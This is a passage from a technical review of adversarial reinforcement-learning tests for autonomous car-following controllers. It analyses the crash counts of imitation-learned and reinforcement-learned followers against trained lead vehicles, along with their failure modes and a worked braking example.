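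With both cars at 30 m/s, a response time of one second, α = 2, b = 3.9 and B = 6, the safe distance is 87 m. By this standard, a follower 60 m behind on a slippery road is too close. RSS is stricter than the earlier calculation because it accounts for a lead vehicle that brakes to a standstill and a follower that accelerates during its response time. If the lead vehicle is also limited to braking at 3.9 m/s², the safe distance drops to 47 m.

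*ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula at the other extreme to decide whether a crash was physically avoidable. It assumes that the follower reacts instantly and brakes as hard as the road allows. In the same situation on the slippery road, the formula gives a minimum distance of 40 m, even if the lead vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² to a standstill. A crash from 60 m would be avoidable by this formula, although the follower was already breaking the RSS rule before the lead vehicle braked.

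The difference affects what engineers should repair. If the follower had enough room but braked late, its policy is at fault. If a two-second gap is too short for a slippery road, the target headway, which the designers chose for both followers, is partly at fault. The minimum speeds in the Surrey comparison mostly remove this second problem because the adversary can never stop.

### Unlimited colliders and likely crashes

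Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for Benchmarking Collision Avoidance Mechanisms in Autonomous Vehicles*, trained an adversary without such limits in TORCS, a car-racing simulator, and used it to compare two driving systems. The adversary received 200 points for a collision and lost points at every step in proportion to its distance from the target car, so the reward favours fast collisions. The framework also allows for adversaries that make the target hit a third car, or that exploit its evasive manoeuvres to push it off its route.

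This test is suitable if the concern is a driver who wants to ram the car, and it covers attacks from every side. It works less well for finding a controller's mistakes. Kuutti and colleagues object that in the published examples the adversary approached the target from behind at high speed, which made the crash extremely difficult to avoid and would have put the adversary at fault on a real road. Putting the adversary in front and limiting what it can do removes most such cases, but it also means that the Surrey comparison doesn't cover cars that cut in or approach from the side.

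Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a crash. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied it to a car approaching a crosswalk, where the search program controlled the pedestrians' movements and the errors in the car's sensors. To favour likely events, the program lost points at each step according to how unusual its action was under a simple statistical model of pedestrians. To favour crashes, it lost a further 10,000 points if a run ended without a collision, plus 1,000 for every metre left between the car and the nearest pedestrian.

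Knowing which failures are likely helps engineers decide what to repair first, but the Surrey adversary doesn't rank failures by likelihood. It gets the same reward for an absurd sequence of accelerations as for a common one if both produce the same headways. Even a likely crash may not be the car's fault, though. Kuutti and colleagues note that the pedestrians would be to blame for most of the crashes Koren and colleagues found. The car in that test followed a simple hand-written rule and responded only to people already in the road, so pedestrians could walk into it from the kerb. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that the car didn't drive safely and used it only to demonstrate the method.

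Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, confirmed the problem and tried to solve it by counting a collision as a success for the search only if the car had broken the RSS rules for more than a chosen share of the run. They drew 1,000 action sequences from each trained search policy. With the original reward, the car was blameless in the most common type of crash, such as a pedestrian walking into its side as it slowed down. With the RSS reward, the car had broken the rules at some point in every crash, and in most of them for more than a quarter of the run. In their example of a crash that was clearly the car's fault, however, the car failed to stop because the search had introduced sensor errors. The Surrey adversary can't introduce such errors, so its crashes are easier to blame on the driving policy.

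Corso and colleagues also gave their search a reward for finding crashes that differed from those it had already found. A similar reward would be useful in the Surrey set-up, where the small entropy bonus does little to encourage variety.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) describes a version of the method that searches for failures that occur in one system but not in another, and demonstrates the framework on an aircraft collision avoidance system. Applied to car following, this version would search for lead-vehicle manoeuvres that crash the imitation follower but not the reinforcement follower, or the reverse. In the Surrey comparison, each follower faces adversaries trained against it, which is a fair way to look for its worst weaknesses but doesn't show how the two followers respond to the same manoeuvre.

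### Adversaries for rule-based cruise control

Other groups have tested conventional cruise controllers against trained lead vehicles. In *Automatic Testing With Reusable Adversarial Agents*, Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues (2019) wrote the limits on the adversary as formal rules ranked by priority. If the adversary obeys all of them, its reward at the end of a run depends on how badly the follower violated its own safety rule. If the adversary breaks any, it receives a penalty that increases with the importance of the broken rule, so it can't gain by breaking an important rule to keep a minor one.

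Qin and colleagues tested an adversarial lead vehicle in CARLA against a controller that uses a fixed formula to set the throttle from the distance and speed difference. The adversary chose among three accelerations and caused a violation in about 55% of runs. Training took 1.9 hours with a neural network and 4.8 hours with a lookup table, and the success rates were almost the same. They also proved that, under certain conditions, an adversary that defeats one controller will also defeat a slightly changed one or succeed from a different starting position. The main advantage of the method is therefore that a team could keep using the same adversary as it revises its follower.

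Reusing an old adversary makes it harder to tell whether a revision to the follower helped. The adversary targets the previous version's weaknesses, so the revised follower could pass simply because its weaknesses are different.

The limits in this test were also looser than in the Surrey comparison. The lead vehicle could slow to 0.1 m/s. In one starting position that led to a failure, both cars were travelling at 12 m/s about 10.5 m apart, a headway of less than 0.9 seconds that was set by the test rather than the follower. The follower could still have avoided the crash by braking as hard as the lead vehicle within that time, but it had little room for error.

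*Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios* (Chang, Vargas and colleagues, 2026) puts the adversary at the head of a line of cars that use adaptive cruise control. Falsification means searching for a case in which a system violates its specification. The adversary has to make the cars behind it crash into each other while keeping a safe distance itself. This is a more plausible malicious driver than one who invites a collision with their own car, and the setup also tests how a disturbance travels down a line of traffic.

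Chang and colleagues compared their trained adversary with the cross-entropy method, a much simpler search that samples many manoeuvres, keeps the most successful and samples again near those. On a multi-lane highway, the trained adversary found more failures per 1,000 samples, 155 against 118. But in the single-lane line of cars, which is closest to the Surrey test, the simple search found 528 and the trained adversary only 104. The simple search also took half as much time per simulation. The group suggests that it benefited from a template that already fitted the scenario. In an earlier abstract, *Interpretable Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Chang (2026) justifies reinforcement learning by its lack of such prior knowledge, since a template can bias the search.

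This result affects how to interpret a low crash count. Kuutti and colleagues did not compare their adversary with a simpler search, so when it fails to crash a follower, either the follower is robust or the adversary missed a way to cause a crash. The adversary chooses only one number at each step, so a cross-entropy search over braking times and strengths would be easy to add.

### Keeping the adversary realistic

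Limits on speed and acceleration rule out impossible driving, but they still allow a lot of driving that no human would do. To prevent this, *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors* (Hao, Cui and colleagues, 2024) trains a model of human driving on recorded traffic and rewards the adversary for actions that resemble it. According to the paper, adversaries trained without such a reward produce strange collisions, such as two cars meeting tail to tail, which make the resulting safety reports misleading.

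An easier approach needs no human data. In *Adversarial Testing with Reinforcement Learning*, presented at a 2024 software-testing conference, Doreste, Biagiola and Tonella started their adversary as a copy of the driving system under test. They kept rewarding it for driving fast and staying in the right-hand lane, and added rewards for approaching and hitting the car behind. The adversary therefore loses reward if it brakes sharply for no reason. They also ended the episode whenever the tested car overtook, so the adversary couldn't learn to ram it from behind. Their reward for closeness is 1/(1 + distance), which never exceeds 1 and so needs no cap. But balancing rewards only discourages unavoidable crashes, whereas a limit on braking can rule some out.

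The most recent methods test for avoidability while the adversary is driving. Ruan and colleagues cite the Surrey comparison when they warn that rewarding collisions directly can produce implausible or unavoidable crashes. Their own adversary receives two scores at every step, one for how much danger the tested car is in and one for whether braking or steering could still prevent a crash. When the second score falls below a threshold, or is about to, training ignores the danger score and works on restoring the second. Avoidable crashes were not harder to find, at least against the three controllers tested. Across eight types of traffic situation, the adversary caused a crash in 89% of runs, compared with 83% for the best of seven other methods, and it produced fewer moments before the crash at which escape was already impossible.

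*SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combines both ideas. A model trained on recorded traffic lists the 20 most likely next moves for the adversary, and SaFeR picks the one that brings the adversary closest to the tested car while leaving that car a way out. Cui and colleagues checked the results by letting a capable driving program try to escape. On scenarios from Waymo's driving data, it avoided a collision in 86.5% of cases. When they removed the requirement to leave a way out, the adversary's collision rate against a car that replayed its recorded path rose from 76% to 83%, but the driving program escaped in only 53% of cases. Some of the remaining failures may be the driving program's mistakes, so the escape rates are a lower limit on how many crashes were avoidable.

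Unavoidable crashes also make poor training data. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026), a paper on adversarial training for self-driving cars, cites evidence that training on unsolvable scenarios makes a driving system worse in normal traffic.

Much of this machinery is unnecessary for a single lane, where a few lines of arithmetic show whether the follower could have stopped in time. Realism is harder to establish with arithmetic, and it strongly affects how many crashes an adversary finds. When Cui and colleagues allowed only the 10 most likely moves instead of 20, the collision rate fell from 76% to 20%. The Surrey adversary has no such restriction, so its crash counts measure how easily an unrestricted search can make a follower crash and can't be converted into crashes per hour on a real highway.

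## Running the test: how often each follower crashed

Kuutti and colleagues trained a new adversary for each run of the test. Each follower faced five adversaries in each of the four speed ranges, and each adversary trained for 2,500 episodes. In total, there were 40 adversaries and 100,000 episodes. The adversaries caused 11,243 collisions, 11,227 with the imitation follower and 16 with the reinforcement follower.

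The group reports a total of over 8,000 simulated hours. A hundred thousand full episodes would last 8,333 hours, but a collision ends its episode early, so the total could be as low as 7,400. The paper doesn't specify whether the adversaries drove in CarMaker or in the faster proxy network. The proxy seems more likely, because 7,400 hours in real time would take ten months on one machine. If so, the reinforcement follower faced its adversaries in the simulator it had trained in, which may have helped it slightly. The proxy's speed errors were too small to explain much of the difference between the followers.

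### Collisions in each speed range

An episode can contain only one collision, so dividing the mean count by 2,500 gives the share of episodes that ended in a crash.

| Lead vehicle's speed range | Imitation: mean per run | Share of episodes | Total in five runs | Reinforcement: mean per run | Share of episodes | Total in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17–30 m/s | 486.6 | 19.5% | 2,433 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
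| 12–35 m/s | 644.0 | 25.8% | 3,220 | 2.0 | 0.08% | 10 |
| 12–30 m/s | 799.6 | 32.0% | 3,998 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 17–35 m/s | 315.2 | 12.6% | 1,576 | 1.2 | 0.05% | 6 |
| All four | 561.4 | 22.5% | 11,227 | 0.8 | 0.03% | 16 |

The paper's running text misnames the last two speed ranges, but its tables and plots agree with each other.

The 17–30 m/s range matters most because both followers had trained on those speeds, so unfamiliar speeds can't explain the crashes there. The imitation follower still crashed in almost a fifth of the episodes. The reinforcement follower never crashed. According to Kuutti and colleagues, its shortest headway in each episode stayed near the two-second target, so the adversaries didn't come close to causing a collision.

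A better search might have come closer to causing a crash, since the same follower's headway once fell to 1.11 seconds in ordinary traffic. That traffic, however, had lead speeds of up to 40 m/s.

### What the counts measure

These are collisions during the adversary's training, including the early episodes in which it speeds up and brakes almost at random. The count therefore depends both on how soon an adversary learns to cause crashes and on how reliably it causes them afterward. Suppose one adversary causes its first crash around episode 100 and then succeeds in 20% of the remaining 2,400 episodes. Another causes no crashes in the first 2,000 episodes but succeeds in 96% of the last 500. Both cause 480 crashes, but by the end of training the first follower crashes in 20% of episodes and the second in 96%.

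In their later paper on mixture density networks, Kuutti and colleagues say the test measures how easily new adversaries find ways to exploit a follower. The 22.5% is therefore not a crash rate for real roads, and it would change if the adversaries trained for longer.

The counts are also a poor measure of how many different mistakes a follower makes. Within a run, the adversary tends to settle on one type of behaviour that causes crashes and repeat it, so most of the crashes are probably versions of the same mistake.

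For the same reason, a change in one adversary's results could greatly alter the ratio between the totals, which is about 700 to 1. If one more adversary had learned to crash the reinforcement follower in 20% of its last 1,000 episodes, that follower's total would have risen from 16 to 216 and the ratio would have dropped to about 52 to 1. The imitation follower would still have done far worse, but the results don't show that the reinforcement follower is 700 times safer.

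### When the first crash happened

Kuutti and colleagues also report how many episodes the adversaries needed, on average, to cause their first collision.

| Lead vehicle's speed range | Imitation follower | Reinforcement follower |
|---|---|---|
| 17–30 m/s | 563.2 | 0.0 |
| 12–35 m/s | 579.2 | 922.3 |
| 12–30 m/s | 245.3 | 0.0 |
| 17–35 m/s | 1,030.8 | 2,451.0 |

The two entries of 0.0 must mean that no adversary caused a collision, not that one happened instantly, because they are for the two ranges in which the reinforcement-learned follower never crashed. The group's later papers use a dash for this.

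Two other entries, 245.3 and 922.3, cannot be averages over five runs, because the mean of five whole numbers always ends in .0, .2, .4, .6 or .8. Both fit an average over three or four runs. For example, a total of 981 episodes to first crash over four runs gives 245.25, and a total of 736 over three gives 245.33. Probably one or two of the five adversaries never caused a crash, and Kuutti and colleagues left them out of the average. A typing error is less likely, because the conference version has the same figures as the preprint.

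Leaving out the failures makes a follower look easier to crash than it was. Against the imitation follower, adversaries in the 12–30 m/s range caused the most crashes but probably weren't the quickest to find one. Their published mean of 245 episodes is by far the lowest of any range, but an adversary that failed for 2,500 episodes needed more than 2,500. Counting each failure as exactly 2,500 raises the mean to about 696 if one adversary failed and 1,147 if two did, both higher than the 563 for the 17–30 m/s range.

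The mean of 922.3 also seems to conflict with Kuutti and colleagues' statement that the reinforcement follower crashed only at the very end of the adversaries' training. If three or four adversaries caused their first crash at episode 922 on average, at most one of them can have caused its first after episode 2,000. The others caused one well before the end. With only ten crashes in that speed range, the adversaries may have caused a few isolated crashes early on and failed to repeat them, and the text may refer to the later ones. The published numbers can't confirm this.

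The 2,451.0 fits the statement, but it also suggests that training, which stopped at episode 2,500, may have ended too early. If a single adversary caused all six crashes in the 17–35 m/s range, it did so within its last 50 episodes, a rate of about 12%. That is close to the imitation follower's average over whole runs in the same range, and it would mean the test stopped just as it was starting to work. If several adversaries contributed, each caused only one or a few crashes, which may have been luck. Training those five adversaries for another 2,500 episodes would have shown which explanation was right.

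### How much the runs differed

Kuutti and colleagues found that adversaries trained against the same follower within the same speed limits learned clearly different ways of driving. The researchers expected some variation, which is common in reinforcement learning, but they call these differences significant. The paper's tables contain only means, so the spread in the number of crashes has to be inferred from indirect evidence.

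If at least one of the five adversaries in the 12–30 m/s range caused no crashes, the other four caused 3,998 between them, or about 1,000 each. Even if those four had done equally well, the standard deviation would be about 450 and the standard error of the five-run mean about 200. The difference between 799.6 and 486.6 could then easily be chance. *ARC* plots the counts of single runs for repaired versions of the imitation follower, but shows only the average for the original.

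Results varied so much between runs, and episodes within a run were so repetitive, that it is safer to treat the test as 40 adversaries than as 100,000 independent episodes. The two followers still differ when counted this way. In the 17–30 m/s range, the figure of 563.2 fits an average over all five runs, so probably all five adversaries crashed the imitation follower. None of the five facing the reinforcement follower crashed it. If the two followers had been equally easy to crash, and five of the ten adversaries had succeeded, the chance that all five successes were against the imitation follower would be 1 in 252.

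The reinforcement follower's record of no crashes in 12,500 episodes is less reassuring when counted by adversary, because those episodes come from only five adversaries. At 95% confidence, the chance that a new adversary would cause a crash within 2,500 episodes could be as high as 45%. Pooling the two ranges without a collision gives ten adversaries and lowers the limit to 26%, assuming that the chance is the same in both ranges.

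### Why a slower lead vehicle causes more crashes

Lowering the lead vehicle's minimum speed from 17 to 12 m/s raised the imitation follower's mean count from 486.6 to 799.6 when the maximum was 30 m/s, and from 315.2 to 644.0 when it was 35 m/s. Kuutti and colleagues conclude that the lead vehicle can cause collisions more easily when it is allowed to drive more slowly. Neither increase is convincing alone, given how much the runs differ, but both go in the same direction and are consistent with the physics.

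The gap a follower needs for braking grows with the square of the speed difference. On the most slippery road, a follower still travelling at 30 m/s when the lead vehicle reaches its minimum speed needs a gap of 22 m if that minimum is 17 m/s, and 42 m if it is 12 m/s.

The lower minimum speed also gives the adversary more time to set up a crash, because it can accelerate towards 30 m/s for nine seconds instead of 6.5. During that time the gap can widen and the imitation follower speeds up to close it, which is how the crashes illustrated in the paper began. A third possible reason is that the imitation follower learned from recordings in which the lead vehicle never drove below 17 m/s. The test can't separate this effect from the other two.

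A later experiment by the same group agrees with the result. In their paper on safety cages, Kuutti and colleagues tested a small reinforcement-learned network that had trained with these cages, which are rules that make a car brake when it gets too close. The network avoided collisions at lead speeds of 17–40 m/s and 12–30 m/s, but the adversaries reduced its shortest headways much further in the lower range. However, this experiment changed the maximum speed as well as the minimum.

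Raising the maximum speed from 30 to 35 m/s had the opposite effect on the imitation follower. Its mean crash count fell from 486.6 to 315.2 with a minimum of 17 m/s, and from 799.6 to 644.0 with a minimum of 12 m/s. The wider range can't have made the follower harder to crash, because an adversary allowed to reach 35 m/s can still do everything that worked under the lower limit. The adversaries must have learned more slowly with more speeds to explore, or had worse luck. This is direct evidence that the counts partly measure the adversaries' skill.

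By contrast, all 16 of the reinforcement-learned follower's crashes happened when the lead vehicle's maximum speed was 35 m/s. With a maximum of 30 m/s, it never crashed, even when the minimum speed was lowered. The size of the possible speed drop doesn't explain the difference, because the lead vehicle could slow by 18 m/s in both the 12–30 and 17–35 m/s ranges, and only the second produced crashes. The follower had probably trained at up to 40 m/s, so speeds up to 35 m/s may not have been new to it. The pattern may be due to chance, since there were so few crashes, possibly from as few as four adversaries.

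### The ranking from ordinary traffic, reversed

In the adversarial test, the imitation-learned follower crashed more often than the reinforcement-learned one in every speed range. It had looked safer behind an ordinary lead vehicle, where it kept a longer minimum headway.

The adversaries in the 17–30 and 17–35 m/s ranges caused 4,009 crashes with the imitation follower while staying within the limits of the ordinary-traffic test, so different limits on the lead vehicle don't explain the reversal. The adversaries changed how often the lead vehicle braked hard and what the follower was doing when it did.

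The adversarial test was also much longer, at up to 4,167 hours for each follower. The imitation follower's ten-hour result is compatible with at most 0.3 crashes an hour, which would mean about 1,250 crashes over 4,167 hours. It crashed about nine times as often, so the extra hours alone can't explain its number of crashes.

The reinforcement follower crashed 16 times, or about once every 260 hours, and a ten-hour test would almost certainly miss a problem that rare. Nobody knows whether 4,000 hours of ordinary traffic would have caused more or fewer crashes than the adversaries did. The group could have found out by running the scripted lead vehicle for as long as the trained ones.

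The length of the test matters for the imitation follower too. Even by the published averages, which leave out failed runs, the adversaries needed 245 to 1,031 episodes to cause a first crash, or roughly 20 to 86 hours of driving. An adversarial test that stopped after ten hours, or 120 episodes, would often have found no crashes.

The same reversal appeared with another imitation follower, which Kuutti and colleagues trained for their paper on mixture density networks. It learned from the same two hours of recordings as the original, but it predicted a probability distribution over pedal values and used the mean. It did worse than the original in ordinary traffic, with one collision in ten hours. But against adversaries in the 12–30 m/s range, it crashed 63 times per run on average, while the original crashed 800 times.

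## How each follower fails

Kuutti and colleagues describe only the imitation follower's crashes in detail. The Surrey comparison plots four of them, two from each of two training runs, and the group's later paper on mixture density networks plots two more. In all six, the follower was accelerating to close a gap when the lead vehicle braked. The group published no traces of the reinforcement follower's 16 crashes, so their cause is unknown.

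### Two ways to set up the same crash

In one of the two runs in the Surrey comparison, the adversary kept speeding up and slowing down, and the follower sped up after it each time. Once the follower was close and accelerating hard, the adversary braked at its limit of 6 m/s².

In the other run, according to Kuutti and colleagues, the adversary first slowed both cars to a low speed. It then accelerated to its maximum speed, waited until the follower was accelerating hard to catch up, and braked.

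Both adversaries had to stay between 17 and 30 m/s. At their acceleration limit of 2 m/s², they needed 6.5 seconds to go from the lowest speed to the highest, but they could brake back down in 2.2 seconds. The follower therefore had much less time to slow down than to speed up. An adversary using the first strategy could try again about every nine seconds, or more than 30 times in an episode.

A follower can be right to accelerate behind a faster car. A two-second gap has to grow by 2 m for every 1 m/s of extra speed. If both cars accelerate at 2 m/s², the gap has to grow by 4 m every second, so a follower that holds exactly two seconds must be 4 m/s slower than the lead vehicle. When the lead vehicle reaches 30 m/s and stops accelerating, this ideal follower is travelling at about 26 m/s and still speeding up. Its safety depends on how quickly it stops accelerating when the lead vehicle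 brakes.

The two traces in the mixture density paper match the two strategies. In the first, the adversary alternates between low and high speed until the follower runs into it. In the second, it starts slowly, accelerates to a high speed, and brakes while the follower is catching up. These adversaries could slow to 12 m/s. The paper's crash count and time to first crash for the imitation follower match those in the Surrey comparison, apart from rounding, so the traces probably come from the same 12–30 m/s runs and aren't an independent repetition.

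Kuutti and colleagues also plot a repaired version of the follower, apparently behind the same lead vehicle. The repaired follower avoids both crashes, which is some evidence that they were avoidable. In the first trace, its headway never falls below 1.48 seconds.

Six of 11,227 crashes is a tiny sample, and it comes from only a few of the 20 adversaries that faced the imitation follower. The others may have used different strategies.

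### The flaw: headway outweighs closing speed

Kuutti and colleagues conclude that the imitation follower keeps accelerating whenever its headway is above two seconds, even if the lead vehicle is braking and the gap is closing fast. This is clearest in the second trace in the mixture density paper, where the lead vehicle is already braking hard but the imitation follower keeps accelerating because its headway is still long. The repaired follower brakes while its headway is still above two seconds.

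The imitation follower had the information it needed, since relative speed was one of its inputs. It didn't receive the lead vehicle's acceleration, but hard braking changes the relative speed almost at once. If the lead vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² and the follower holds its speed, the closing speed rises by 3 m/s in half a second.

The group suggests that the imitation follower gives more weight to headway because its demonstrator always kept a headway of about two seconds, while the repaired follower concentrates on matching the lead vehicle's speed. They also use this to explain why the repaired follower was much harder to crash even though its minimum headway in ordinary traffic was only 1.13 seconds, compared with 1.74 for the original. If they are right, ranking followers by minimum headway in ordinary traffic can favour the habit that the adversaries exploit.

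There is little evidence for this explanation. A follower that concentrates on matching speeds should have smaller speed differences, but the repaired follower's largest relative speed in ordinary traffic was 10.9 m/s, compared with 8.9 m/s for the original. These are single extreme values from ten hours of driving, so they don't refute the explanation.

A more direct check would be to map the imitation follower's behaviour completely. This would be easy because the follower has no memory and, according to the Surrey comparison, only three inputs. An engineer could fix its speed at 30 m/s and its headway at 2.5 seconds, raise the closing speed from 0 to 15 m/s, and note where the output changes from gas to brake. Testing every combination of 100 values per input would take a million evaluations of a very small network, which a laptop can do in seconds. None of the group's papers includes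 such a map.

*Formulation and validation of a car-following model based on deep reinforcement learning* (2021) shows a different reinforcement-learned follower approaching a stationary car at 15 m/s. It starts to brake when the gap drops below 70 m, at a headway of 4.7 seconds, and stops about 2 m behind the car without braking harder than about 2 m/s². A follower that waited for a headway of two seconds would have only 30 m left and would have to brake at 4 m/s² to stop in the same place. This test needs no trained adversary and would quickly show whether a follower responds to closing speed when its headway is long.

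### A worked example

Suppose the lead vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s. The follower is 70 m behind at 28 m/s, a headway of 2.5 seconds, and is accelerating at 2 m/s² to catch up. The lead vehicle now brakes at 6 m/s². After t seconds, the gap d and the follower's speed v are

d = 70 + 2t − 4t²

v = 28 + 2t

A follower with the flaw keeps accelerating until its headway is two seconds, that is, until d = 2v. This gives

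4t² + 2t − 14 = 0

and t = 1.64 seconds. By then the follower is doing 31.3 m/s and the lead vehicle 20.2 m/s. The gap is 62.5 m, and it is closing at 11.1 m/s.

The follower can still avoid a crash. Suppose the lead vehicle stops slowing at 12 m/s, and the follower starts to brake at b m/s² as soon as its headway reaches two seconds. Compared with a car driving at a steady 12 m/s, the lead vehicle covers another 8.2²/(2 × 6) = 5.6 m while it finishes braking. The follower covers 19.3²/(2b) = 186/b. The cars don't touch if

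186/b < 62.5 + 5.6

so b has to be at least 2.7 m/s². Even the most slippery road in the test allows 3.9 m/s².

Because the follower reacts late, it has to brake harder. A deceleration of 1.3 m/s² would have been enough if it had started to brake at the same moment as the lead vehicle. Any further delay quickly raises the required deceleration, as the table shows.

| What the follower does when its headway reaches 2 s | Braking it then needs | Lowest road friction that allows this |
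|---|---|---|
| Brakes at once | 2.7 m/s² | 0.28 |
| Holds its speed for 1 s, then brakes | 3.8 m/s² | 0.39 |
| Accelerates for another 1 s, then brakes | 4.7 m/s² | 0.48 |
| Accelerates for another 1.5 s, then brakes | 6.7 m/s² | 0.68 |

Braking too gently has the same effect as braking too late. If the follower brakes at once but only at 2 m/s², it hits the lead vehicle with a speed difference of about 10 m/s (36 km/h).

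The result doesn't depend much on the numbers in the example. Suppose a follower reaches a headway of two seconds at speed v, when the lead vehicle has already slowed to its lowest speed u. The gap is 2v metres, and the braking needed is

b = (v − u)²/(4v)

If the lead vehicle is still braking at that moment, the follower needs slightly less deceleration. For v = 30 and u = 12, b is 2.7 m/s². For u = 17, the limit in the four crashes that the Surrey comparison plots, b is 1.4 m/s². With that limit, immediate full braking would fail on the most slippery road only if the follower were travelling faster than about 43 m/s, which is 13 m/s above the lead vehicle's top speed.

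Accelerating while the headway is above two seconds therefore cannot cause these crashes alone, and the follower must also have braked late or weakly after the headway fell below two seconds. Kuutti and colleagues describe only the first mistake. Correcting the second may matter just as much, because a follower that still accelerated but then braked firmly would have avoided a crash in most of these manoeuvres.

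### Why ordinary emergency braking didn't reveal the flaw

The imitation follower coped with hard braking in ordinary traffic. In an example from the mixture density paper, the lead vehicle suddenly braked at 4 m/s² on a slippery road with a friction coefficient of 0.475 and then continued at 13 m/s. The follower braked in time and kept a safe distance.

The difference is the starting headway. A follower in steady traffic is already at its target headway of two seconds, so the headway falls below the target as soon as the lead vehicle brakes. A policy that responds mainly to headway then brakes, and its behavior doesn't show whether it did so for the right reason. In the worked example, the headway starts at 2.5 seconds and stays above the target for the first 1.64 seconds of the lead vehicle's braking, so during that time the follower still has a reason to accelerate.

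Ordinary emergencies also require little braking. If both cars are travelling at 30 m/s with a two-second gap and the lead vehicle slows to 12 m/s at 6 m/s², the follower can avoid a collision by braking at only 1.9 m/s² if it reacts at once, or 2.3 m/s² if it reacts a second late. A follower that never braked hard could pass this test. The adversary first creates a situation where gentle braking isn't enough.

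### The reinforcement follower's 16 crashes

The reinforcement follower crashed only when the lead vehicle was allowed to reach 35 m/s. That speed is within the follower's training range, which Kuutti and colleagues give as 17 to 40 m/s in its original paper. In six of the crashes, the lead vehicle also had to stay above 17 m/s, so its speed and braking were both within the training range. If unfamiliar driving caused those six crashes, the unfamiliar part was the sequence of manoeuvres.

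Without traces of these crashes, the following explanations are conjectures.

One possible explanation is that high speed left the follower too little room. By the formula above, a follower that reaches a two-second headway at 35 m/s behind a lead vehicle doing 12 m/s must brake at 3.8 m/s². That is just below the limit of 3.9 m/s² on the most slippery road, so a short delay would cause a crash. This could account for some of the ten crashes in the 12–35 m/s range. It explains the other six poorly, because slowing from 35 to 17 m/s requires only 2.3 m/s², and the follower had no crashes in the 12–30 m/s range, which requires 2.7 m/s².

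The reinforcement follower may also have a milder form of the imitation follower's flaw, because its reward included a small bonus for moving towards the target headway even when the gap was closing fast. But Kuutti and colleagues later trained a follower with the same headway reward and inputs, using a different algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). It kept a safe distance from adversaries driving at 17–40 m/s and at 12–30 m/s. This suggests that neither the reward nor high speed is enough to cause crashes. The evidence is limited, though, because the follower faced only three adversaries in each range, and none could both slow to 12 m/s and reach 35 m/s.

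A third possibility is that an adversary repeating an unusual manoeuvre for minutes pushes the follower's memory into a state that training never corrected. During training, the group updated the network on sequences of 80 decisions, or 3.2 seconds, and reset the memory to zero at the start of each update. In a test episode, the memory runs on for up to 7,500 decisions, or five minutes. But the same follower drove through 120 five-minute episodes of ordinary traffic without a crash.

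These explanations predict different things, and with only 16 crashes an engineer who had the recordings could check each one by hand.

### Networks that were too small

The group also trained a deliberately undersized network of each kind. Both crashed in ordinary traffic, but in different ways.

The small imitation network, which crashed six times in ten hours, had only ten neurons and about 60 parameters. Kuutti and colleagues plot two of these crashes, one on a nearly dry road (friction coefficient 0.9) and one on a slippery road (0.5). In both, the lead vehicle braked at 5 m/s², and the network began to brake but then accelerated into it. The crash on the nearly dry road shows that a lack of grip wasn't the main problem.

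The small network made a worse mistake than the full-size follower. It accelerated when its headway was already too short, so it responded wrongly to headway as well as to closing speed. The group attributes this to the network having too few parameters to generalise to inputs outside its recordings. This is plausible because the network is built from piecewise linear functions, so beyond the edge of its training data the signal behind its output continues in a straight line, possibly towards more gas.

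The failure was brief and hardly affected the averages. The small network's mean headway over ten hours was 1.88 seconds, close to the full-size follower's 1.99. In a second ten-hour test, a rule-based safety system overrode the network when it braked too little. The overrides covered 360 decisions, a total of 14.4 seconds or less than 0.1% of the test, and there were no crashes.

The small reinforcement network had one layer of 50 neurons and no memory, and was trained with DDPG. It crashed in all 120 episodes of the ordinary-traffic test, even though the lead vehicle wasn't trying to cause crashes. Its mean headway was 1.31 seconds, and it drove 4.6 m/s faster than the lead vehicle on average. If it started each episode 80 m behind, it would reach the lead vehicle after about 17 seconds, so most of the crashes probably happened early in the five-minute episodes.

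The network was large enough to represent a safe policy. The group trained another network of the same size with the safety system switched on, and that network then drove for ten hours without a crash or any help from that system, although its headway once fell to 0.79 seconds. Training by trial and error alone had failed to find such a policy. The lack of memory probably doesn't fully explain the failure, because the group's earlier three-layer follower also had no memory and completed its ten hours without a crash.

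Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't guarantee a robust follower. In the same kind of ordinary traffic, the small reinforcement network crashed 20 times as often per episode as the small imitation network, despite being the larger of the two. The networks differ too much in size and training method for a fair comparison of the two approaches, but an ordinary-traffic test is clearly worth running first, since both networks crashed in it within ten hours.

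### Recognising each failure in a log

A log of both cars' speeds, the follower's pedal and its headway is enough to tell most of these failures apart. If the lead vehicle's speed is missing, the closing speed can be calculated from how quickly the gap shrinks, since the gap is headway times follower speed. In the worked example, the follower has a headway of 2.11 seconds at 30.8 m/s, which is a gap of 65 m. After 0.2 seconds, it has a headway of 2.02 seconds at 31.2 m/s, which is a gap of 63 m, so the cars are closing at about 10 m/s.

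The log has to start well before the impact. If the follower in the example held its speed after reaching a two-second headway, it would crash 3.5 seconds later, or 5.2 seconds after the lead vehicle began to brake. The adversary's preparations take at least another 6.5 seconds. When Kuutti and colleagues collected training data for their repaired follower, they kept only the last second before each crash. In the example, the headway is down to about 0.6 seconds when that second begins, and the recording misses the follower's earlier decision to keep accelerating.

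| Failure | Speeds | Follower's pedal | Headway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size imitation follower | Lead vehicle slows while the follower speeds up | Gas, then late or weak braking | Above 2 s when the lead vehicle starts to brake |
| Small imitation network | Follower slows briefly, then speeds up again | Brake, then gas | Already below 2 s when the gas returns |
| Small reinforcement network | Follower is faster than the lead vehicle for most of the episode | Too much gas or too little brake | Falls towards zero without any hard braking ahead |

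The pedal entry for the small reinforcement-learning network is inferred from its average speeds, because the group didn't publish a pedal trace.

The best way to find the imitation follower's flaw is to search for moments when the headway is above two seconds, the gap is closing quickly and the follower is still speeding up. Pressing the gas alone isn't a reliable sign, since a car at highway speed needs some gas to maintain its speed. The search should also include episodes without a crash, because the follower may make the same mistake without crashing if the road is dry or the adversary is less skilful.

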